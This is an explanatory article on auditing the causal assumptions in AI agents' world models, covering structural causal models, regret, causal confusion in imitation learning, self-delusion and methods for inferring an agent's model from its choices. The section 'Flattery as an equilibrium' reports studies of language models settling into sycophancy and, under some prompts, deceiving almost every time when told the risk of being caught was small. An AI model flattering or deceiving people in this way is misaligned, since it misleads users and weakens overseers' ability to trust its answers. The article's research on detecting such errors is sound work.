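# Auditing the causal assumptions in AI agents' world models

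## Causal models, world models and what an audit compares

An AI agent's world model is its expectations about what will follow from its situation and the action it chooses. Some agents have a separate simulator, a learned program that predicts the next camera image or the next state of a game. In others, the world model is evident only in their choices. A causal audit examines which things the agent treats as causing which others, and whether its expectations would still hold if the agent or someone else intervened to change one of those things. The subject draws on machine learning, on the theory of causal models associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and on epidemiology, whose researchers often have to judge treatments from records of decisions they did not control.

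Cosmos Policy, a robot model released for general use, has the kind of flaw such an audit could find. It is a neural network that proposes actions for a robot arm, predicts what the cameras will see next, and assigns a value to how well the task will go. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeds in 98.4% of attempts. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether its values separate good actions from bad ones. They took successful demonstrations, kept the opening actions, altered what came after (a weaker grip, an early release) and replayed each altered sequence in the simulator to see whether it failed. The average value was 0.601 for the 484 sequences that failed and 0.603 for the successful sequences from the same starting points. A randomly chosen success received a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 49.7% of the time,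 which is about the rate expected by chance.

Xu and colleagues trace the possibility of this error to the training data. Suppose the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x. Then for any predictor f(x, a) that uses both situation and action, the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which ignores the action, fits the data equally well. The proof shows only that a predictor that ignores the action can fit the data this well, so whether a particular network ignores the action has to be tested.

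### Seeing and doing

An invented medical example shows how much the two kinds of prediction can differ. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a disease that a quarter of the population naturally resists. Of the resistant people, 95% have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Physicians give a drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

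| | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing: physicians decide who gets it | 0.74 | 0.32 | +0.42 |
| Doing: an official decides for everyone | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

In the hospital's records (the first row), the drug appears to save lives because 74% of the patients who received it were resistant, compared with 5% of those who did not. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. It raises the chance of treatment, through blood pressure and the physician's decision, and also the chance of survival. When an official gives the drug to everyone, the treated group is the whole population, of which a quarter is resistant and a quarter survives.

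### Writing a causal model down

A structural causal model, or SCM, makes a story of this kind exact. It has four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model explains; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from some of the other variables in V and some of those in U; and a probability distribution over U. The model's causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable its function uses, and no loops.

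The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the medical example, do(drug = 1) removes the rule by which physicians responded to blood pressure, so resistance no longer affects who gets treated, but its effect on who survives is unchanged.

A causal Bayesian network carries less detail, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable where an SCM has a function. The joint distribution is the product of the terms P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the variables with arrows into Vᵢ. As Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, set it out, such a network is causal if dropping the terms for the variables someone has set gives the right distribution under every intervention:

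P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over the variables not in X,

for outcomes v that agree with x, and zero for all others. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, has a homely illustration: the sight of smoke makes fire more likely, and switching on a smoke machine need not.

A causal influence diagram describes an agent by adding decision and utility nodes to the graph, where utilities are the quantities the agent is meant to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes the example of a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect clicks, which are the utility. The node for the posts has no function to determine its value until the agent supplies a policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. With a policy in place, the model becomes an ordinary SCM, open to the same interventions as any other.

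Regret is the expected utility an agent loses by following a policy π instead of the best available policy π\*, or δ = E[U | π\*] − E[U | π]. In the medical example, let survival count as 1 and death as 0. An agent that can see blood pressure does best by treating exactly the patients with high blood pressure, and 47% of the population then survives. An agent that read the first row of the table as the effect of the drug would treat everybody, and 25% would survive, so its regret is 0.47 − 0.25 = 0.22.

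### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Association, or seeing, concerns how likely y is among cases where x occurs, P(y | x). Intervention, or doing, concerns how likely y would be if someone set x, P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in cases where what actually happened is already known. In the medical example, one can ask how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. The answer, about 2%, comes from the model's functions because no experiment can go back and treat those patients. According to Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, answering interventional questions requires a randomised trial or a causal Bayesian network, and answering counterfactual questions requires structural equations, or at least some of their properties.

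Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every SCM, complete knowledge of one of the three levels leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first two levels, because for any SCM there is another that produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention.

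Their smallest example uses two fair coins, U₁ and U₂. In model A, treatment X copies the first coin and recovery Y copies the second, so treatment has no effect on recovery. In model B, X is 1 when the coins match, and Y copies the first coin, except that Y is also 1 when X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Without intervention, that combination never occurs in model B, because X = 1 requires matching coins. Both models therefore generate the same data, in which X and Y look like independent coin flips. If an intervention sets X to 1, however, the probability of recovery is 1/2 in model A and 3/4 in model B. The difference comes from a case that observation never reaches, and so did the robot's error.

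More observational data does not supply the information needed to answer questions about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, in the family of models it studies, a fixed number of bits can be enough to describe all the observational answers for n variables, while the interventional answers need on the order of n² bits, even with infinite observations.

An assumption about the causal graph does help. Suppose the hospital's records include blood pressure, and the analyst knows the causal graph, in which resistance influences treatment only through blood pressure. The analyst can then compute the survival rate of treated patients with high blood pressure (100%) and with normal blood pressure (1.6%), and weight each rate by that group's share of the population: 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25. This is the interventional answer, obtained from the records and the assumed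 graph. The effect is called identifiable because the data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. If blood pressure were instead a consequence of the drug, the same calculation would generally give a wrong answer, and the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

### Explicit and implicit world models

Researchers use "world model" for different things. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a model explicit if it contains a simulator of the environment's dynamics that can generate imagined futures, and implicit if its knowledge of the world lies in the network's learned representations, with no separate simulator. An auditor can give actions to an explicit model's simulator and read off its predictions, but can't do this with an implicit model.

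An audit needs a broader sense of "implicit" than the tutorial's, one that includes whatever an agent's choices reveal. Richens and Everitt show that the policy of a sufficiently adaptable agent is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model of its environment, under conditions discussed in "Recovering an agent's causal model from its choices". This means that anyone who knows how the agent would act under each change to the environment can work out the model. Levine points out that the result doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

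Representing a world model is a stricter standard than the behavioural one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes criteria for it, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if that computation passes through an intermediate state corresponding to the robot's position on a floor plan. Further conditions exclude cases where the correspondence is a trivial by-product of the data or the task. An agent could meet the behavioural standard and fail this one, so an auditor should be clear about which standard a finding concerns.

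Most learned simulators are transition models, which take a state and an action and return a distribution over the next state. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, note that even research on causal reasoning in agents often treats world models as little more than transition models. They also give three conditions under which a transition model's prediction for an action equals the effect of do(action). Every action must have some chance of occurring in every state (positivity), the recorded outcome of an action must be the one that setting the action would have produced (consistency), and no unmeasured common cause may link action and outcome once the state is known. Randomising the actions satisfies the last condition. Where the conditions fail, the prediction describes only cases in which somebody happened to take that action.

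Each of the earlier examples breaks one of these conditions. The robot data break positivity because they contain only one action per situation. The hospital records leave a common cause unmeasured if they omit blood pressure. A language model or other sequence model trained on such records and then used to prescribe also runs into a problem that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls delusion. In the records, a prescription was evidence that the patient was probably resistant. If the system treats its own prescription as the same sort of evidence, it will grow confident about the patient's survival because of a choice it made. The paper's remedy is to treat actions the system has generated as interventions.

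Even a transition model that is right about every action can lack structure among the variables. Kori and Russo use the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue one. Suppose that a certain push always ends with both blocks displaced. Perhaps the red block knocks the blue one along, or perhaps the gripper touches both. One transition model fits either story. Now somebody glues the red block to the table. If the red block was doing the pushing, the blue one will stay where it is, and if the gripper was touching both, the blue one may still move. Only a model with arrows between the blocks has an answer ready, because only such a model separates the mechanism that changed from those that did not. (It also presupposes that "red block" and "blue block" are the right variables, a problem for "When the causal variables must themselves be learned".)

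### Three models and three questions

An audit involves three models. The true model is how the environment works, the agent's model is how the agent takes it to work, and the auditor's model is how the auditor takes it to work. An agent with a harmless goal can still cause harm if its model is wrong. Levine imagines a delivery drone that drops a pizza into traffic because its map marks a highway as the drop-off point. The auditor's model can also be wrong. Auditors usually have data, some experiments and a graph they consider plausible, so a mismatch between their model and the agent's may be their own mistake, but they tend to write as though they had the true model.

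An auditor has to establish what the agent assumes, whether those assumptions are true, and whether any errors matter. For the first, the auditor reconstructs the agent's model from its simulator, its internals or its choices. For the second, the auditor compares that model with the environment, by experiment where possible and otherwise through the auditor's own model, with whatever uncertainty that brings. The third answer can depend on where the agent is used. An agent that believes the drug raises survival from 0.32 to 0.74 is wrong about the population, and it has a regret of 0.22 if it treats everybody. In a clinic that sees only patients with high blood pressure, the belief is still false, but treating everybody is the best policy, so the regret is zero.

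Predictive accuracy, the figure developers most often have, does not settle any of the three questions. On the question of the agent's assumptions, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which ink hue tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures, where relying on either shape or hue would have given a perfect score. After edits to single digits, their answers differed from labels based on shape in 26% of cases, exactly as often as labels based on hue would have.

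Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a learner will be wrong about interventions. Suppose two models fit every observation but disagree about a share d of the possible interventions. Whatever a learner concludes from the observations, it will be wrong on average about at least d/2 of the interventions if the world follows the less favorable of the two models. If the models disagree about configurations that never occur without intervention, collecting more observations does not lower the bound. This is a worst-case result, and a learner with good built-in assumptions may do better in practice, but an auditor cannot tell whether it has from its accuracy on observations.

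Accuracy on ordinary cases can rise while accuracy about interventions falls. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of DreamDojo, a robot world model, before and after further training on data from a humanoid robot. The smaller version's score for completing tasks under normal commands rose from 14 to 92, but its score for predicting failure when the commanded action should fail fell from 48.7 to 23.1. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data made up mostly of successes.

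An accuracy score weights an error by how often the situation appears in the test data, whereas regret depends on what the agent does and how much worse the outcome is than it could have been. Cosmos Policy completed nearly all its tasks even though its values carried almost no information about failure, so those values would have been little use for choosing between candidate actions. Correcting the error did not make the robot better at its tasks. After Xu and colleagues retrained the network on verified failures, it ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time, but the robot completed 94.8% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks, compared with 96.4% for a network given the same amount of extra training on the ordinary data.

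## When an error in a causal model becomes dangerous

An error in an agent's causal model does harm through the choices it leads to, so the cost of those choices is a natural measure of how serious the error is. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent follows whichever policy has the highest expected utility in its own model. Combining this assumption with the definition of regret gives a formula. Let M be the true model, M̂ the agent's model, and σ a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, represented here as an intervention on the environment. The regret is then

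δ(σ) = max_π E_M[U | π, σ] − E_M[U | π̂, σ], where π̂ is the policy that maximises E_M̂[U | π, σ].

The agent uses its own model to select π̂, but the actual value of π̂ depends on the true model. An error is decision-relevant if δ(σ) exceeds an acceptable limit under some shift the agent may encounter. The formula does not specify the limit or the plausible shifts, so the auditor has to choose and justify both.

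If M̂'s estimate of every policy's expected utility is off by at most ε, the regret is at most 2ε, because the estimate can be at most ε too low for the best policy and at most ε too high for the chosen one. But a small error in a probability can cause large regret when the stakes are high. Suppose an action gains 1 unit of utility but risks a disaster that loses 10,000. An agent that puts the risk at one in 100,000 expects to gain 0.9 units and acts. If the risk is really one in 1,000, the agent loses 9 units on average each time it acts, although its probability was off by less than 0.001. A large error can also cause no regret, as with the agent that misjudged the drug's effect but worked in a clinic where every patient had high blood pressure.

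Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe two wrong models of the same tax, only one of which leads to a worse decision. The tax rate rises with income, and a worker chooses how much effort to put in. One worker believes the tax is a fixed share of income. Another believes it is a straight line, with a constant rate on each extra pound and a lump sum added or subtracted. Both fit their beliefs to their own tax bills. For example, suppose the tax on income z is z²/4, the cost of effort x is x²/2, and income equals effort apart from small random shocks. Both workers then predict their own tax bills almost perfectly. The best effort is 0.67. The second worker chooses exactly that, because the fitted line has the right slope at that income, even though it implies that somebody with no income would receive a payment of 0.11. The first worker mistakes the average rate for the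 rate on extra earnings, chooses 0.80, and loses about 4% of the achievable payoff.

### Kinds of causal error

An imagined agent that runs greenhouses could go wrong in at least six ways.

| Error | What the agent assumes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed arrow | The thermometer reading determines the air temperature | Warms the thermometer while the plants freeze |
| Missed confounder | Open vents make plants grow (staff used to open them on sunny days) | Opens the vents on cold, dull days |
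| Missed effect of its own action | The price of electricity does not depend on how much it buys | Switches on a thousand heaters at the cheapest hour and drives the price up |
| Wrong strength | Fertiliser helps three times as much as it does | Overfeeds the plants |
| Mechanism wrongly taken to be stable | A given valve setting always delivers the same amount of water | Floods the beds after somebody fits a stronger pump |
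| Missing variable | Nothing in the model stands for mould | Seals the greenhouse to save heat, and mould spreads |

These kinds of error overlap, since a missed confounder is also a missing variable, but they start to cause harm at different times. The error about the valve has no effect until the pump changes, while the error about fertiliser does harm from the first day. They also need different tests, which are described in "Which errors an audit finds, bounds or misses".

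### Two models that agree on all the training data

An error can stay hidden throughout training and then reverse the agent's choice. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical agent chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, Z, is either 1 or 0, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can observe, and only types 1 and 4 have Z = 1 without help. The agent is grounded, which means that it correctly predicts the effects of its own actions in the training environment. There, treatment 0 works for types 3 and 4 (40% of patients) and treatment 1 works for types 1, 2 and 4 (60%). The agent gives treatment 1, and its regret is zero.

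Now the agent moves to patients who also take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table shows each type's outcome under do(Z = 1), first in the true model and then in an alternative the agent might hold.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, treatment 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| True model, treatment 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
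| Alternative, treatment 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Alternative, treatment 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The two models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure would have been 1 anyway. They differ only for the other three types, which never have Z = 1 in training, so no amount of training data can distinguish the models. An agent that holds the alternative model expects 0.8 from treatment 0 and 0.4 from treatment 1, so it gives treatment 0 and gets 0.2. Treatment 1 would have yielded 0.8, so the regret is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

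Both models have the same arrows, with blood pressure, treatment and patient type all affecting the outcome, so an auditor who checked only the agent's causal graph would find nothing wrong. Observing the agent in training does not help either, because its behaviour there is compatible with preferring either treatment under the second drug (the bounds are in "What observed behaviour leaves undetermined"). A small trial of the second drug would show which model is true, because the two predict such different results. The example is built to make the disagreement large, so it cannot be used to estimate how often real agents have errors of this size.

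### The asthma rule

The best-known real case dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought it probably arose because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. The doctors added that people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster.

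The rule correctly predicted deaths under the care that hospitals were already giving. Using it to decide admissions would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that made its predictions correct. In terms of the greenhouse table, the error was to treat a mechanism (how hospitals respond to asthma) as stable when using the model would change it.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma error, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but nobody could tell what similar errors the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so have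 looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same error about asthma, somebody could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model made of separate, readable curves to records of 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they tested, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated that in pneumonia data from 1989, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. They found similar patterns in intensive-care records spanning three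 decades. Patients with a blood sodium level above 155 were less likely to die than those at 145, although 155 is more dangerous, and patients received more fluid replacement from about 150 upwards. For creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, the misleading pattern grew stronger over the years. Lengerich and colleagues attribute this to more effective treatment, so better care can make the records a worse guide to what would happen without it.

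### Causal confusion

An agent that learns by copying can be wrong about why its teacher acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking will usually still be braking a moment later. The network learns to brake only when the light is already on, so on the road it never starts to brake. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

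The telltale sign is that more information leads to worse behaviour. De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the networks with this extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by other researchers, which compared networks with and without a record of the car's recent path in a realistic driving simulator.

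| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Human interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Their remedy is to treat each possible set of causes as a hypothesis. With n input variables there are 2ⁿ such sets. The researchers train a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it learns a policy for every set. They then choose a set either by running some of the policies and keeping the set whose policy earns the most reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. Both methods use an intervention, which the recordings could not provide.

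Later work studied specific forms of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat their previous action and proposes a remedy that requires no interaction with the environment during training. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes causal confusion in reward functions learned from people's preferences, which persisted in three robot tasks even with many comparisons.

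Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call the family "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They note that some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and blame covariate shift, in which the copying agent's own mistakes take it into situations the expert never met. The two diagnoses are compatible, since a policy that relies on the wrong cue fails when the situations change. Guo and colleagues study a small network that learns to correct a large robot model from a human operator's interventions. If the small network receives the large model's proposed action as input, it can cancel that action and try to learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. They prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the whole behaviour for any training set, so more data does not remove the shortcut. Hiding the proposed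 action does remove it, and success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data. However, the proof is algebraic and holds regardless of the causal structure, so this case is at best loosely related to the brake-light example.

### Self-delusion

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) links causal confusion to self-delusion in sequence models through hidden confounders. In the driving example, the confounder is the hazard on the road, which makes the expert brake, and braking turns on the light. In self-delusion, the confounder is something the expert knew but the copying system doesn't.

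*Shaking the foundations* works this out with two boxes, one holding a prize (worth +1) and the other a frog (worth −1). An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, without the expert's knowledge. In those records, every opened box contained the prize. When the model itself picks box 1 at random and treats the choice as one more observation, Bayes' rule gives

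P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the probability stays at ½. The mistake affects decisions as soon as the system has an alternative to guessing. Suppose it could look inside first, at a loss of 0.2 in reward. A deluded system expects +1 from guessing, so it guesses without looking. Guessing actually earns 0 on average and looking first earns 0.8, so the regret is 0.8. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a more familiar version, in which a model learns from a stock trader with private information and predicts that any trade it makes will be profitable.

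The problem disappears if the system can observe what the expert knew, and it shrinks if the system can infer the hidden fact from its other observations. Treating actions as interventions also requires the right causal graph. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the system would be right to be certain that the prize was in the box it opened.

### Why more data need not cure the error

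An agent that keeps learning after deployment might be expected to correct itself. Often it will, but its new data depend on what it does, and what it does depends on its model. Esponda and Pouzo analyse where this loop can settle. In their framework an agent has a set of models it is able to entertain, each labelled by a parameter θ, and the truth may lie outside the set. For an agent that takes action x with probability σ(x), the misfit of a model is

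K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))], summed over the actions x,

where Q is the true distribution of consequences y and Q_θ is the one the model predicts. (Here σ stands for the agent's strategy, not for a distribution shift.) A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a strategy that is best given the agent's beliefs, where those beliefs include only models with the smallest misfit under that same strategy. If the agent's behaviour settles down at all, it settles into such an equilibrium. Because σ(x) weights each term, an action the agent never takes contributes nothing, and the agent's beliefs about it can be as wrong as its set of models allows.

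One example is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones, when performance is actually pure chance and feedback has no effect. An unusually bad performance is normally followed by a better one, and an unusually good one by a worse one. An instructor who does not allow for this sees students improve after criticism and decline after praise. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance, the next one is better by 0.8 standard deviations on average. More years of teaching only make that figure more precise, so the instructor becomes too critical and never discovers the mistake.

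Similar problems in medicine can have higher stakes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technique improves, nobody learns that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receive it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the new data can even make a harmful model look better. In their hypothetical example, a hospital that used to give radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients starts giving it only to those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. If six-month survival is 70% for slow tumours with or without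 treatment, and 40% with treatment and 20% without for fast ones, the change widens the gap between the groups from 30 to 50 points. The model then separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because patients who could have lived with treatment are dying. Interpreting a model's accuracy after deployment therefore requires knowing the previous treatment policy, since a similar improvement could have been a sign of benefit if the hospital had previously treated nobody.

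### Flattery as an equilibrium

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this framework to language models, including their tendency to agree with users who are wrong, known as sycophancy. In their model an agent gives either a flattering answer or an honest one and wants approval. Flattery wins approval at rate p_S and honesty at rate p_H. An agent with a correct model learns both rates and is honest whenever p_H > p_S. The misspecified agent has only one number, θ, for both: it takes flattery to succeed at rate θ and honesty at rate 1 − θ. If it flatters a share π of the time, the best-fitting value is

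θ\* = π · p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and it prefers flattery when θ\* is above 0.5. Xu, Qu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if p_H > 0.5 > p_S. Honesty must succeed more than half the time and flattery less than half, which is a much stricter condition than honesty paying better.

Suppose p_H = 0.8 and p_S = 0.6. An agent that always flatters fits θ\* = 0.6. It correctly expects 60% approval for flattery, but it expects only 40% for honesty, which it never tries, so it keeps flattering at a regret of 0.2 per answer. An agent that is always honest fits θ\* = 0.2, expects 80% approval for honesty, and stays honest. Flattery looks better to the agent whenever the share of flattering answers is above π = 0.75, so occasional honest answers don't change its behaviour. With one honest answer in ten, θ\* is still 0.56, even though those honest answers earn approval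 twice as often as the always-flattering agent would have predicted. When both approval rates are below 0.5, whichever behaviour the agent adopts makes the other look better, so it switches back and forth.

To test this, Xu, Qu and colleagues ran six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, through repeated choices with artificial approval rates. The models were mostly honest where the theory requires it, varied widely between runs where both rates were high, and switched answers most often where both were low. The models were not trained during these 50-step runs, but each saw its last ten results in its prompt. A simpler rule, which repeats an answer after approval and changes it after disapproval, would produce a similar pattern, so the results do not show that the models hold the one-number belief. In a second experiment, prompts gave the models different beliefs about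 the risk of being caught in a deception. Models whose prompt made the risk seem small deceived almost every time, even as the actual risk approached certainty. This may reflect obedience to the prompt as much as an inability to learn.

Developers often collect preferences by asking a rater to choose between two answers, such as a flattering one and an honest one. Approving one means rejecting the other, so the two approval rates add up to 1, the one-number model is exactly right, and the stricter condition reduces to the ordinary one. Rates of 0.8 and 0.6 can arise only when raters judge the answers separately or against other answers. Even then, an agent able to keep two separate numbers would correct itself after trying both kinds of answer often enough. The theory can be tested directly. After a long run of flattering answers at these rates, an agent using the one-number model should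 predict that an honest answer will win approval only 40% of the time.

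## Recovering an agent's causal model from its choices

An auditor who only watches an agent flatter people will not find out whether the agent may be wrong about the effects of honesty. If the agent has no simulator to query, the auditor can change the agent's circumstances and see when its choice changes. Levine uses a thermostat to show why this is informative. If somebody connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it chills the room, because it turns on the air conditioner when the temperature drops. It works only while the wiring stays the same. An agent that kept the room warm after every wiring change it was told about would need to know what each wire does, and an auditor could infer that knowledge from its responses.

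### The switching method

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, nothing else affects both, and the agent can see neither. The agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if Y = 1 and a sure payment of 0.5. The auditor wants to know p, the probability the agent assigns to Y = 1 under do(X = 1).

The auditor announces that a random device will set X to 1 with probability α and will otherwise set Y to 0. The bet pays nothing if the device sets Y to 0, so its expected payoff is αp. An agent that maximises its expected payoff takes the bet when αp is above 0.5 and the sure payment when it is below. If the agent switches at α = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Varying α therefore lets the auditor calculate p, whereas a single choice without the device would show only whether p is above or below 0.5.

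Finding the agent's belief under do(X = 0) takes the same steps, except that the auditor pairs do(X = 0) with do(Y = 1). Without this change, an agent whose belief is 0.3 would prefer the sure payment at every α and never switch. Pairing with do(Y = 1) makes the bet attractive when α is small. The bet is then worth 0.3α + (1 − α), and the agent switches at α = 0.714. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises the agent's estimate of P(Y = 1) from 0.3 to 0.8, so X causes Y in the agent's model. To find how often the agent expects X = 1 without any intervention, the auditor mixes "leave everything alone" with do(Y = 0). A switch at α = 0.909 implies that P(Y = 1) = 0.55, which requires P(X = 1) = 0.5 because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The auditor now has the agent's whole model of X and Y without having observed either variable.

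Richens and Everitt prove that this works in larger environments. Their procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and moves upstream, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition by induction. An agent that can control its utility despite disturbances must know how the utility's direct causes work, then how the causes of those causes do, and so on.

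### What the theorems assume

In the exact version of the theorem, the agent follows the best policy under every intervention the auditor might announce. Its choices then determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. In the approximate version, the agent's regret is at most δ under every intervention. Its choices then determine each conditional probability to within an error γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, by a further theorem, anyone with a causal model accurate to within a small ε can find policies whose regret is proportional to ε.

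Each premise has a cost for an auditor.

| Premise | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility | The payoff of every action, for all values of the variables that affect it | The auditor must establish the agent's goal first |
| All mixtures of local interventions | Setting, shifting or flipping any variable by a rule that ignores the others, or hiding some of the agent's inputs, with any chosen probabilities | Many experiments, some of them impossible or dangerous outside a simulator |
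| The agent knows the intervention | Its policy can depend on what the auditor has changed | The auditor must inform the agent and have reason to think it believes the announcement |
| Bounded regret | The agent does nearly as well as possible under every intervention | Checking this requires the best policy for each case, and so a good model of the environment |
| No effect of the decision on the environment | The action affects the payoff but none of the other variables that determine it | The theorem excludes most robots and other agents that act over time |

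The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables, because finding a variable's direct causes may require the auditor to fix the other variables in every possible combination. With ten binary variables, that is up to 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 switching points, and with twenty it is up to about 10.5 million.

The utility is also hard to establish. Levine points out that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal. Levine also notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both goal and model, because many pairs of the two produce the same choices. In the betting example, suppose one agent believes that p = 0.8 and values the prize at 0.75, while another believes that p = 0.6 and values it at 1. Both value the bet at 0.6α, so they switch at the same point whatever the sure payment is. An auditor could try to tell them apart with a bet at known odds,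 setting Y to 1 with probability α and to 0 otherwise. The first agent would then switch at α = 0.667 and the second at α = 0.5. But this calibration works only if the agent believes the announced odds. An agent that values the prize at 1, believes that p = 0.6, and expects the device to fail in a quarter of its attempts to set Y to 1 would also switch at α = 0.667.

The assumption of bounded regret is hard to meet for an agent that has learned only from observation. In an example from Richens and Everitt, an agent predicts a label from a feature that the label causes. To adapt to interventions on either variable, it must learn the direction of causation from interventions, data gathered under changed conditions, or assumptions built into its training.

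The theorems hold for "almost all" environments in which the best policy depends on the distribution of the variables. One exception is an environment where a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and not its average. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to respond to such a variable, so an auditor cannot learn about the variable from the agent's choices. The recovered model also leaves out everything that has no effect on the utility. If a delivery drone's utility does not depend on injuries to bystanders, the switching method will not recover what the drone's model implies about the causes of those injuries, which may be the auditor's main concern.

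### Agents that are nearly optimal

Suppose p is 0.8 and the agent's regret never exceeds 0.05. The agent may then choose the worse option whenever the two differ by no more than 0.05, so it can switch anywhere between α = 0.5625 and α = 0.6875. At these two points, the formula gives estimates for p of 0.89 and 0.73. Conversely, an observed switch at 0.625 is compatible with any true value of p from 0.72 to 0.88.

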